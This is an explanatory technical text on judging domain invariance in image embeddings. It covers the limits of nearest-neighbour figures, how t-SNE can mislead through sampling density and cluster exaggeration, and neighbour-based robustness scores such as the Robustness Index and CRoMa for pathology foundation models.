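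*CycDA* (2022) uses a control of this kind. It adapts a human-action classifier from labelled web images to unlabelled videos. For each of several video frames, it shows the five nearest web images in the feature spaces of three networks: one trained only on the web images, one after alignment that ignores classes, and one after alignment that uses them. The video frames and the set of web images searched are the same for all three networks, so only the training differs.

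Without adaptation, the network retrieved neighbours from different categories. Alignment that ignored classes slightly increased the number of correct neighbours, and after class-aware alignment most were correct. For a frame of a child clapping, the first two networks retrieved several pictures of children, none of which showed clapping. The third retrieved pictures of clapping with no children in them. This is better evidence than a single row of correct matches, because it shows which images the earlier networks grouped together and the third did not.

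The comparison still has limits. Class-aware alignment is designed to bring video frames together with web images of the same category, so its training aims for more class matches. The network had also trained on unlabelled video, so the video frames were not from an unseen domain. The gallery contained only web images, so a video frame of a different action could not be retrieved as a nearer match. *CycDA* also shows failures of the adapted network and attributes most of them to misleading backgrounds and to actions that look alike.

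A further control is to train a network on a deliberate shortcut. A researcher could add a small coloured square to each PACS training image, with one colour for each class. If changing the square's colour changes the trained network's prediction, the network relies on the square. When this network is given a sketched giraffe with the giraffe-coloured square, the nearest neighbours may well be photographed and painted giraffes, just as they would be for a network that recognised the animal. If the retrieval figures for the two networks look the same, they cannot show whether a network recognises giraffes or squares. The square's colour is also domain-invariant, so a network could learn domain-invariant features and still be useless on ordinary sketches, which have no square.

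### How many queries, and how to choose them

Most neighbour figures have room for fewer than a dozen queries. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ queries at random, and the check fails for none of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For eight queries this upper 95% bound is 31%, so a figure with no failures is compatible with a check that fails for almost one sketch in three. The bound is 45% for five queries (the number in the AlexNet figure), 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. A single failure among eight queries raises the bound to 47%. Eight rows of five neighbours contain 40 images but are a sample of eight, because the neighbours of one query tend to succeed or fail together.

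All of these bounds require random queries. If the check fails for half of 200 sketches, about 100 successes remain, more than enough to fill a figure with eight. Hand-picked queries show that successes exist but don't bound the failure rate. A network's accuracy sometimes suggests that someone chose the queries. AlexNet's top-1 error rate on the test images was 37.5%, and a classifier with that error rate would get five random test images all right only about 10% of the time. Since class matches largely follow correct predictions, five perfect rows from such a classifier would more likely reflect selection than luck. The Toronto team did include results for many more test images in its supplementary material.

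The choice of queries also affects comparisons between methods. Suppose two methods each retrieve a correct match for 70% of queries and their failures are independent. Each method would then succeed where the other fails on 21% of queries. With 1,000 queries, supporters of either method could fill a figure with 200 examples in which it wins. In the captions to their comparison, Hu and colleagues explain which colours mark correct and incorrect matches, but not how they chose the queries.

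It is better to fix the number of queries and draw them at random, with the same number from each class, before looking at any neighbours. Each class then has only a small sample, so even if none of ten horse sketches fails, the failure rate for horses could still be as high as 26%.

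## What a t-SNE plot of class clusters shows

A t-SNE plot can show thousands of images at once, so the researcher doesn't have to pick a handful of queries. But it doesn't show the original distances in the embedding. t-SNE uses optimisation to reduce each image's hundreds or thousands of coordinates to two, which preserves some properties of the embedding and discards others.

### From office objects to nebulae

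An early plot of this kind appeared in *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013), which studied the features of a network trained on ImageNet. The team used t-SNE to plot pictures of office objects from two domains, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Pictures of the same kind of object clustered together whichever camera took them, and the team saw this as a qualitative sign that the features had removed some of the bias between the domains.

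This pair of domains was an easy case. Sener, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation*, reported that a network trained on pictures from one camera, with no adaptation, correctly classified 96% to 98% of pictures from the other. When one domain was the collection's Amazon product pictures, accuracy was only 45% to 67%.

Ganin and colleagues used t-SNE to show the effect of domain-adversarial training, plotting source and target images with and without adaptation and colouring the points by domain. The two colours overlapped much more after adaptation, and they observed that more overlap went with higher target accuracy. Their method trains for marginal invariance, so the plot suits their claim. But the colours carry no class information, so the earlier interval with reversed labels would look perfectly invariant in such a plot. Sener and colleagues similarly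 wrote in 2016 that domain invariance does not necessarily give features that separate the classes in the target domain.

A more recent example from astronomy is *Machine learning the gap between real and simulated nebulae* (Belfiore, Ginolfi and colleagues, 2024), which used domain-adversarial training to classify clouds of ionised gas as H II regions (gas around young stars), planetary nebulae or supernova remnants. The source domain was 2,016 simulated nebulae, and the target domain was a catalogue of observed ones. A section titled "Visualising domain-invariant features" shows t-SNE plots of the raw inputs, the embeddings after adversarial training, and the embeddings after adversarial training with noise added to the simulations. Each point's hue gives its class, and its shade, light or dark, gives its domain.

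Simulated and observed nebulae are clearly separate in the plot of raw inputs but largely share clusters in the plot with adversarial training and noise. Accuracy on the observed nebulae, judged against an earlier team's classifications, was 67% with ordinary training, 73% with adversarial training, and 90% with both adversarial training and noise. Noise without adversarial training gave 82%, so adversarial training accounted for only part of the gain.

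### How t-SNE places the points

The name stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, a method that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It starts by converting the distances from each image $i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

This Gaussian formula gives most of the probability to close images and almost none to distant ones. The width $\sigma_i$, which differs from image to image, sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The researcher chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until $2^{H_i}$ equals it, where $H_i$ is the entropy of image $i$'s probabilities in bits. Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours, so an image that gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest would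 have a perplexity of 30.

The algorithm then combines the two directions as $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ images, so that the values sum to 1 over all ordered pairs.

Each image also has a position $y_i$ on the two-dimensional map. The map has its own probabilities, with a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

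The numerator is heavy-tailed, meaning that it falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian does. A Gaussian of width 1 falls to half its peak at a distance of 1.2 and to 1% at a distance of 3. The heavy-tailed curve falls to half its peak at 1 and to 1% at 10. Close pairs therefore stay at about the same distance, while pairs with a weak connection move about three times as far apart. This gives crowded points more room on a flat map and widens the gaps between groups.

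Finally, the algorithm moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

t-SNE begins from an initial layout and usually inflates the $p_{ij}$ for a while to pull groups together. It stops when small moves no longer improve the layout. Many layouts can meet that condition, so the starting positions affect the result.

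The divergence treats the two kinds of mistake differently. If two images are close in the embedding ($p = 0.1$) but far apart on the map ($q = 0.001$), their term in the sum is $0.1 \ln 100 = 0.46$. If they are far apart in the embedding ($p = 0.001$) but close on the map ($q = 0.1$), the term is $0.001 \ln 0.01$, or about $-0.005$.

The negative term doesn't make it beneficial to join distant images, because the $q_{ij}$ must sum to 1 and any probability given to a false pair is taken from the true ones. If all other pairs keep their relative proportions, the total divergence is 0.37 when the map separates close images and 0.10 when it joins distant ones, so the penalty for separating close images is still almost four times as large.

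A claim of domain mixing assumes that photographs and sketches that appear next to each other on the map are also close in the embedding. t-SNE penalises placing distant points close together less than it penalises placing close points far apart, so it does less to prevent the error that would make this assumption wrong.

### Colouring by class and by domain

t-SNE does not use class or domain labels. The researcher adds them afterwards as colours, and the same layout can look very different depending on whether the points are coloured by class or by domain.

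A t-SNE plot coloured only by class does not show whether domains mix. A plot of PACS might have seven clean clusters, one for each class. Within the giraffe cluster, photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches might be thoroughly mixed, or each domain might form a separate patch. The two cases look the same if all the giraffe points are the same colour. A reader also couldn't tell if the plot contained only photographs.

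*An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (Choi, Rodriguez and Young, 2024) provides an example with real networks. Each panel plots one dataset, with the points coloured by digit. After a network had adapted from MNIST to street-view house numbers, its plot of MNIST showed clearly defined clusters. The same network classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly but only 33% of the house numbers. Choi and colleagues also plotted the house numbers, found no distinguishable clusters, and did not claim that the features were invariant. A reader who saw only the MNIST panel could easily have concluded that they were.

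Guo and Lovell (2023), in *Domain-aware Triplet loss in Domain Generalization*, coloured the same t-SNE layouts of PACS by class and by domain. They used a network pre-trained on ImageNet after a single step of training on PACS. The plots showed clear boundaries between domains rather than between classes. Colouring by class alone would have suggested that the network had not yet learned to separate the classes, but it would not have revealed the grouping by domain. Researchers colour plots of pathology models by hospital to check for the same kind of grouping.

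A plot coloured only by domain doesn't show which class each point belongs to. Readers need both labels for every point, either in two panels with the points in the same positions or in a single plot like that of Belfiore and colleagues.

### What survives the flattening

t-SNE preserves local neighbourhoods better than larger-scale structure, so two images that are among each other's closest neighbours in the embedding usually appear close together on the map. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier evaluations and concluded that t-SNE is suitable for finding neighbours and identifying clusters. It also concluded that t-SNE can show how much classes mix, although it tends to exaggerate the distance between them.

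The size of a cluster in the plot reveals little about how spread out its features are. Suppose photographed giraffes lie within a small region, and sketched giraffes form a separate group with the same arrangement but ten times the spread. t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to the point's surroundings, so the widths for the sketches are also ten times larger. The ratio $\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert / \sigma_i$ stays the same, and so do the probabilities. If the groups are too far apart to share neighbours, t-SNE therefore has no information for drawing one larger than the other.

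Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Once two groups are several widths apart, the $p_{ij}$ between them are practically zero, whether the real gap is ten widths or a hundred. The positions of the clusters then depend largely on the starting layout and on how the clusters repel each other. Choi and colleagues noted that the cluster of 1s lay near the 4s and 7s, which their networks often mistook for 1s. The error counts show these confusions, but the positions of the clusters alone would be weak evidence for them.

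### How sampling density changes the picture

The number of images can determine whether two domains appear to mix. To save time, common implementations consider only about three times as many neighbours for each image as the perplexity, or about 90 at a perplexity of 30, and set all other probabilities to zero.

Suppose a network embeds images of one class, giraffes, in three dimensions. The photographs are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the sketches are spread over an identical square shifted by 0.1 in the third dimension. Style therefore has a small but perfectly consistent effect.

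With $n$ images per domain, each point has about $n\pi r^2$ images from its own domain within a distance $r$. It has about $n\pi(r^2 - 0.01)$ from the other domain if $r$ exceeds 0.1, and none otherwise. If we ignore the edges of the square, the 90 nearest neighbours of each image are as follows.

| Images per domain | Distance to the 90th neighbour | Neighbours from the other domain | Likely plot |
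|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 | about 42 | domains mixed |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 | separate islands |

In the dense sample, each image's 90 nearest neighbours all come from its own domain. Nothing in the t-SNE objective then pulls photographs and sketches together, so t-SNE can draw them as separate islands. The change from a mixed plot to separate islands comes at about 2,900 images per domain. The network's embedding is the same in both plots, so the islands don't prove a large domain effect, nor does the mixed plot prove invariance.

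A score computed in the full embedding would not change in this way. A linear classifier can separate the two squares perfectly at either sample size, so the proxy A-distance is 2 in both cases. The neighbour check can also give a different result from the plot. In the sparse sample, the t-SNE plot looks mixed, but the five nearest neighbours of a typical image lie within about 0.09 of it, so all five come from its own domain.

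A very small sample can even force groups to mix. PACS has 28 combinations of class and domain, so a plot of 500 images, divided evenly, has about 18 of each. A sketched giraffe then has only 17 other sketched giraffes as neighbours, too few for a perplexity of 30. The algorithm has to widen $\sigma_i$ until images from other classes or domains receive some probability, however far away they are. If photographed giraffes are the next closest, the two domains will appear connected.

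### Clusters that t-SNE exaggerates or hides

Theory offers some support for the usual reading of these plots. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. Their proof showed that each cluster shrinks on the map, but did not show that different clusters stay apart. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) pointed out this gap and proved that the clusters do stay apart under fairly general conditions.

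These results establish that if the data have strong clusters, t-SNE will show them, but a reader of a published plot has to infer the structure of the data from the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that this inference can fail badly, because any t-SNE plot with well-separated clusters could also have come from data in which those clusters are barely separated.

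Their proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between different images does not change the probabilities $p_{j|i}$, and so does not change the set of possible plots. Every exponential in the Gaussian formula for $p_{j|i}$ is multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose images of the same class are 1 unit apart and images of different classes are 3 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Images of different classes are now only 4% further apart than images of the same class, instead of three times as far apart. A t-SNE plot would not show the difference between the original distances and the new ones.

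Bergam and colleagues measure this change with the silhouette score. For each point, the score compares the average distance $a$ to its own cluster with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$S = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score near 1 means strong separation, and a score of 0 means almost none. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

Adding the constant has the same effect as giving each image an extra coordinate of its own, which is zero for every other image and has the same large value in each case. Random detail spread over many dimensions has a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant can be useful, because doing so may filter out noise. Using real measurements of 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions, they also constructed an "impostor" data set with much weaker clusters. Its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from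 that of the original data.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is also unaffected by adding a constant to all squared distances, because their order doesn't change and every query keeps the same neighbours. An embedding in which other classes are only slightly further away could produce both correct retrievals and well-separated t-SNE clusters, so agreement between the two figures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

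The second main result is that t-SNE can produce strikingly different plots from nearly identical distances. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, then changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. The plot depended on which changes they made. They designed these changes, and a trained classifier's embedding may have much clearer structure. But distances in high-dimensional data often vary little, so the example isn't purely artificial.

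A single added point can also hide clusters. The team drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the overall average, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, a typical point is about 0.7 times as far from the average as from another member of its own group, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. This is an extreme version of the hubs described earlier. A researcher who sees no separation between domains should therefore check for hubs before concluding that the domains mix.

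t-SNE can also hide outliers. Each image's probabilities $p_{j|i}$ must sum to 1 even if all its neighbours are far away, so t-SNE has to place an isolated image near other images. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how far a single outlier can appear from the other points, however extreme it is in the data. In one of their tests, on financial data from 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions with the most variance, kept most of them separate.

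This failure matters especially for out-of-domain inputs. If a researcher plots thousands of training images and a few unfamiliar sketches, the sketches may appear inside the training clusters even though they lie far outside them in the embedding. Jeon and colleagues view t-SNE's treatment of outliers more favourably, citing a user study in which people identified outliers better with t-SNE than with PCA. Both findings can be true, since some outliers remain visible on a map that understates their distance. But the fraud example shows that a lack of visible outliers isn't good evidence that an unfamiliar domain lies within the training data.

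### The case for a qualitative reading

Many researchers know about these problems and make only modest claims. In *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017), Haeusser, Frerix and colleagues wrote that they interpreted their t-SNE plots "only qualitatively" because the results depend on random optimisation and on settings such as perplexity. They reported the perplexity and sample size, and added a measurement from the full embedding.

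That measurement was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which transforms the embeddings of two domains and compares their averages. With a suitable transformation, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it measures marginal invariance. The team compared ordinary training on the source domain, training that directly reduces MMD, and their own associative method, which links source and target images while accounting for the source classes.

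| Source and target | Training | MMD | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | Source only | 0.101 | 15.7% |
| | Associative | 0.042 | 8.1% |
| | Reduces MMD | 0.017 | about 19% |
| House numbers to MNIST | Source only | 0.074 | 30.7% |
| | Associative | 0.211 | 2.4% |
| | Reduces MMD | 0.040 | 28% or 34% |

(For the last row, the paper gives different error rates in two places.)

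On the synthetic digits, the network trained to reduce MMD had the lowest discrepancy, and its t-SNE plot showed similar distributions for the two domains, yet it made more errors than the network with no adaptation. On the task from house numbers to MNIST, the associative network had by far the highest discrepancy and the lowest error. Greater overlap between domains can therefore accompany lower accuracy on the target, contrary to the pattern Ganin and colleagues observed. There was some sign of the problem in Haeusser and colleagues' plots for the synthetic digits, where the classes were harder to distinguish after training to reduce MMD.

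Another defence is that a plot can reveal a domain effect with little effort. A plot is stronger evidence that a domain effect exists than that it doesn't. Because t-SNE doesn't use the domain labels, hundreds of points are unlikely to form islands that match those labels by chance. Such islands suggest that the embedding contains domain information or that the domains contain different classes. They don't show that the effect is large, as the example with 10,000 giraffes demonstrates. Guo and Lovell used their plots in this way, although they already suspected a domain effect. Examples of a plot revealing an unsuspected one are harder to find.

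*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers frequently use projections such as t-SNE plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, 75 of which used t-SNE. Researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method, for tasks that neither suits, such as comparing the distances between clusters. Across all methods, 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method, and almost none reported settings or random seeds. These papers come from visualisation research, so the rates may differ in machine learning.

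Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use such methods. Five had trouble choosing which plot to present because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of them were unsure how to choose the settings. If a researcher tries several perplexities and publishes the plot with the cleanest clusters, the figure has the same selection problem as a row of hand-picked queries.

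### What a well-mixed plot can support

A plot coloured only by domain gives evidence about marginal invariance. If the plot also shows class, and the domains mix within every class cluster, it offers some support for class-conditional invariance at the scale of local neighbourhoods. Neither plot tests paired invariance, because the reader cannot tell which sketch corresponds to which photograph. The plots are even less able to test functional invariance, because t-SNE computes the layout without the classifier head. The earlier embedding, whose style coordinate is small but heavily weighted by the head, would probably look well mixed.

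The choice of images can also change which property a plot tests. Belfiore and colleagues plotted equal numbers of observed nebulae from each class to make the figure easier to read. H II regions made up 80.5% of the sample from which they drew their target data, but only a third of the simulated nebulae. By the earlier argument about unequal class proportions, if the embedding were marginally invariant, the classifier's error rates on simulations and observations would sum to at least $0.805 - 0.333 = 0.47$. Without added noise, the best adversarial network's error rates were 3% on simulations and 27% on observations, which sum to 0.30. If the 27% refers to the unbalanced sample, the embedding cannot have been marginally invariant. Balancing the classes hides the difference in class proportions and makes the plot a better test of class-conditional invariance, which is more useful for classification.

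A few additions would make such plots much easier to assess:

- **Several random seeds.** A pattern that appears in only one layout may come from the starting positions.
- **Several perplexities.** At least one should be well below the number of images in each combination of class and domain, so that the algorithm doesn't have to borrow neighbours from elsewhere.
- **Sample sizes.** The researcher should report the number of images for each class in each domain, and repeat the plot with a smaller or larger sample to see whether the domains separate or merge.
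- **A score from the full embedding.** One option is the silhouette score with domains as the clusters, computed separately within each class. Another is the proxy A-distance within each class, which can detect a small but consistent shift that barely affects the silhouette score. In the giraffe example, photographs and sketches have a silhouette score close to 0 and a proxy A-distance of 2.

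## Counting neighbours by class and by domain

For every image in a collection, a researcher finds the nearest neighbours in the full embedding and records how many share its class and how many share its domain. The counts cover the whole collection, whereas a row of retrieved images covers only a few queries. They also measure how well the domains mix, which readers of a t-SNE plot have to judge by eye. Much of this work comes from pathology, where the domain is usually the hospital.

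To make a pathology image, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it with dyes and scans it. Hospitals use different dyes, procedures and scanners, which can make similar tissue look different. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) note in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that in the Camelyon collection of lymph-node images, those from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another.

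A scanned slide is too large for most networks to process whole, so researchers cut it into small tiles. They usually embed the tiles with a foundation model, a network pre-trained on a large collection of tissue images, and train a small classifier on the embeddings. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, the classifier can use the colours of each hospital's slides as a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis.

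### Four types of neighbour

A neighbour may or may not share the query's class, and may or may not share its domain, which gives four types:

| | Same domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Same class** | SS | SO |
| **Other class** | OS | OO |

The first letter refers to the class and the second to the domain.

Suppose the query is a tumour tile from hospital A. An SS neighbour, another tumour tile from A, could be close because both tiles show a tumour or because both have A's colours, so we can't tell from its position which matters more. An OO neighbour, such as a normal tile from hospital B, shares neither property, so it must be close for some other reason.

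Comparing SO and OS neighbours separates the two explanations. An SO neighbour is a tumour tile from B, which shares only its class with the query, and an OS neighbour is a normal tile from A, which shares only its hospital. If SO tiles tend to be closer than OS tiles, class affects distance more than hospital does. Two tiles might be close because both contain a fold in the tissue, but such coincidences matter less over thousands of queries.

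The four types also make a flaw in the usual neighbour figure easier to see. If the gallery contains only the training domains, a query from a new domain can have only SO and OO neighbours, so there are no OS images that could rank above the SO images.

### From counts to scores

The first of these scores came from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Their Robustness Index divides the number of neighbours that share the query's class by the number that share its hospital. If $\mathrm{SS}_i$, $\mathrm{SO}_i$ and $\mathrm{OS}_i$ count each type among the $k$ nearest neighbours of tile $i$, the index is

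$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i (\mathrm{SS}_i + \mathrm{SO}_i)}{\sum_i (\mathrm{SS}_i + \mathrm{OS}_i)}.$$

PathoROB, a later public benchmark for pathology models, kept the name but changed the formula. It drops the SS neighbours and reports a proportion:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i}{\sum_i (\mathrm{SO}_i + \mathrm{OS}_i)}.$$

This version runs from 0, when every informative neighbour is OS, to 1, when every one is SO.

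Grisi and colleagues replaced the counts with distances. For each tile, they find the five nearest SO tiles and the five nearest OS tiles, however far away these are, and average the cosine distance to each group. The Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa, is

$$\mathrm{CRoMa}(i) = \frac{d^{\mathrm{OS}}_i - d^{\mathrm{SO}}_i}{d^{\mathrm{OS}}_i + d^{\mathrm{SO}}_i}.$$

A tile's score is positive when the SO tiles are closer and negative when the OS tiles are closer. A model's overall score is the median over all tiles.

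Suppose a tile's ten nearest neighbours are five SS, one SO, three OS and one OO. Six share its class and eight share its hospital, so the ratio is $6/8 = 0.75$. The proportion is $1/(1+3) = 0.25$. The margin uses five tiles of each type, so some of them lie outside these ten neighbours. If the average distances are 0.30 for the SO group and 0.20 for the OS group, the margin is $(0.20 - 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30) = -0.20$. All three scores indicate that the hospital has more influence than the class.

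The ratio and the proportion always agree on which influence is stronger if they use the same neighbours, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when SO neighbours outnumber OS neighbours. But they can differ greatly on how much stronger it is, because SS neighbours pull the ratio towards 1 without adding any information. With 55 SS neighbours in the example instead of five, the ratio would be almost balanced at $56/58 = 0.97$, while the proportion would still be 0.25.

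Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the margin, which is an advantage when comparing models. Grisi and colleagues found that typical distances differed by a factor of up to 80 among four models that embed whole slides.

### Ten models and five medical centres

To compare models, de Jong and colleagues built a data set of 2,000 tiles from TCGA, a large public archive of cancer slides. The tiles covered five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres. They took ten slides from each available combination of cancer type and centre, and ten tiles from each slide. They then computed the ratio for ten foundation models with $k = 50$.

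Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with a ratio of 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93, and the lowest of the ten, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. For every model except Virchow2, the centre determined closeness more strongly than the cancer type did throughout the nearest 200 neighbours.

What counts as a good ratio depends on the mix of tiles, because even an embedding that ignores the centre has some neighbours from the same centre by chance. Its ratio therefore can't tend to infinity, which the paper describes as the ideal. In this data set, an embedding that grouped the tiles perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, and one with no structure would score about 1. Virchow2's 1.2 is much closer to an even balance of 1 than to 4.

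A linear classifier trained on Virchow2's embeddings identified the medical centre of 95.7% of tiles but the cancer type of only 78.6%. Across all ten models, accuracy for the centre ranged from 93% to 99.3%. A model such as Virchow2 can therefore have more SO than OS neighbours even though a linear classifier can recover the centre of almost every tile from its embeddings.

The team also classified each tile by a vote of its nearest neighbours and, for each misclassified tile, collected the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, the only two types with tiles from all five centres. If the centre had no effect on distance, about a fifth of the wrong votes would come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 the closest of these neighbours was from the same centre (an OS neighbour) in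 more than 95% of cases.

This result is strong evidence about classifiers that vote by neighbours, because they use only distance. A linear classifier, however, could in principle ignore the directions that encode the centre. The team found that a linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify the tiles that the neighbour vote often got wrong because of the centre. That suggests a shared cause, but some tiles may be hard for any classifier.

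The t-SNE plots supported the counts. When the same layout was coloured once by cancer type and once by medical centre, the centres generally formed clearer clusters than the cancer types, and for Phikon-v2 they separated almost perfectly. The idea for the index came from such a plot in earlier work, where de Jong and others noticed that tiles from models trained on TCGA clustered by medical centre.

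Some of what looks like an effect of the centre may come from individual slides. The nine other tiles from a query's slide always count as SS, and they resemble the query for many reasons. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, studied nine prostate biopsies from a single hospital, so differences between hospitals could not affect the result. In seven models, between 55% and 64% of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide, compared with 11% expected by chance. Tiles from the same slide share staining, but they also share a patient and perhaps a tumour, so not all of this closeness is an artefact. Grisi and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding tiles from the query's own slide before finding neighbours.

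### Tiles with no informative neighbours

Ebbert and Della Corte report that PathoROB's creators tested 20 models and found average scores between 0.463 and 0.877. A weakness of the index is that these averages leave out many tiles, because it can use a tile only if at least one of its $k$ nearest neighbours is SO or OS.

Grisi and colleagues measured how often this happens. They evaluated 20 pathology models on PathoROB's version of Camelyon, which has 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue from two hospitals, with equal numbers in each combination of class and hospital. They chose $k$ with PathoROB's procedure, which finds the neighbourhood size that gives each model the best classification accuracy and takes the median over models, and got $k = 11$.

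With $k = 11$, only 10% to 46% of tiles had an SO or OS neighbour, depending on the model, and the rest contributed nothing to the score. SS tiles, which the index discards, made up 86% to 93% of the neighbourhood. This is partly due to the procedure for choosing $k$, because a vote on the class works best in a small neighbourhood full of SS tiles.

Across the models, the first SO or OS tile had a median rank of about 149, so a figure with five neighbours per query would rarely include one. It would mostly show tumour tiles beside other tumour tiles from the same hospital, which looks like perfect retrieval but gives no evidence about domain invariance.

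The following models show how the index and the margin compare on Camelyon. DINOv2-B is a control trained on ordinary photographs rather than pathology images.

| Model | Index (SO/(SO+OS)) | Tiles counted by the index | Median margin | Tiles with margin ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.66 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.52 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
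| UNI | 0.11 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.56 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

UNI shows how the missing tiles can make the index misleading. For the typical tile, the nearest SO and OS groups are almost equally far away. UNI's index of 0.11 suggests that the hospital matters much more than the class, but it describes fewer than one tile in ten.

Hibou-L is an extreme case. Its margin of −0.44 means that the nearest tiles of the same class from the other hospital are about 2.6 times as far away as the nearest tiles of the other class from the same hospital. The first SO tile has a median rank of 9,089. Since each hospital contributed 10,200 tiles, most tiles from the query's own hospital rank ahead of the first tumour tile from the other hospital.

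Grisi and colleagues tested whether the index's main defect was that it ignored distance. They kept the 11-tile neighbourhood but gave closer neighbours more weight. The scores changed by at most 0.07, and the models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.99, where 1 means identical order). The fixed neighbourhood limited the index more than ignoring distance did.

The new margin also ranks models in nearly the same order as the old index, with a correlation of 0.95, so it adds little for someone who only wants to choose between models. Its main advantage is that it scores every tile, which lets a researcher see how many tiles do badly and which ones.

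Median margins on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 of the 20 models had a positive median. But every model had tiles for which the hospital mattered more than the class. The average margin of the worst tenth of tiles ranged from −0.07 for GenBio-PathFM to −0.66 for Hibou-L. This average could differ greatly between models with similar medians. Midnight-12k had a median of 0.11 and a worst-tenth average of −0.35, while H-optimus-1 had a median of 0.08 and a worst-tenth average of −0.14.

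A negative tail by itself is not very surprising, because some normal tissue looks like a tumour and some tiles contain only a little of the tissue that gives them their label. Such tiles could be closer to the other class whatever their staining. The size of the tail is more informative, especially when the low-scoring tiles come mainly from one hospital or one kind of tissue. Grisi and colleagues propose looking for such patterns but have not yet tested this on any model.

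### Hospital decodability and the choice of data

A much simpler measure would have ranked the models in almost the same order as the median margin did. Grisi and colleagues predicted each tile's hospital by a vote among its 11 nearest neighbours. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%, and models with higher accuracy tended to have lower median margins (rank correlation −0.94). Accuracy in identifying tumours by the same kind of vote was much less strongly correlated with the margin (0.56).

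This is consistent with the earlier point that a feature can be decodable without dominating distances, because a vote by neighbours depends on distances and so measures something close to dominance. The correlation therefore doesn't imply that other measures of decodability, such as a linear classifier's accuracy, could replace the margin.

A model whose features identify the domain also does not always perform poorly on new data. In Ebbert and Della Corte's tests, slides were easiest to identify from the features of the HistoEncoder model (90.3%), yet it was also the most accurate at grading tissue on slides it had not used for training (59.7%, against 47% to 52% for the others). HistoEncoder had been pre-trained specifically on prostate tissue, which may have helped it capture both the grade and the individual slide. The tests used only nine slides, which is too few to establish a general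 pattern.

A model can also have a good margin with weaker class information. The control model, DINOv2-B, had a higher median margin on Camelyon than 11 of the pathology models, although it identified tumours less accurately than any of them. The margin compares the influences of class and domain on distance, so it can favour class even when both are weak. It should therefore be reported alongside a measure of classification accuracy.

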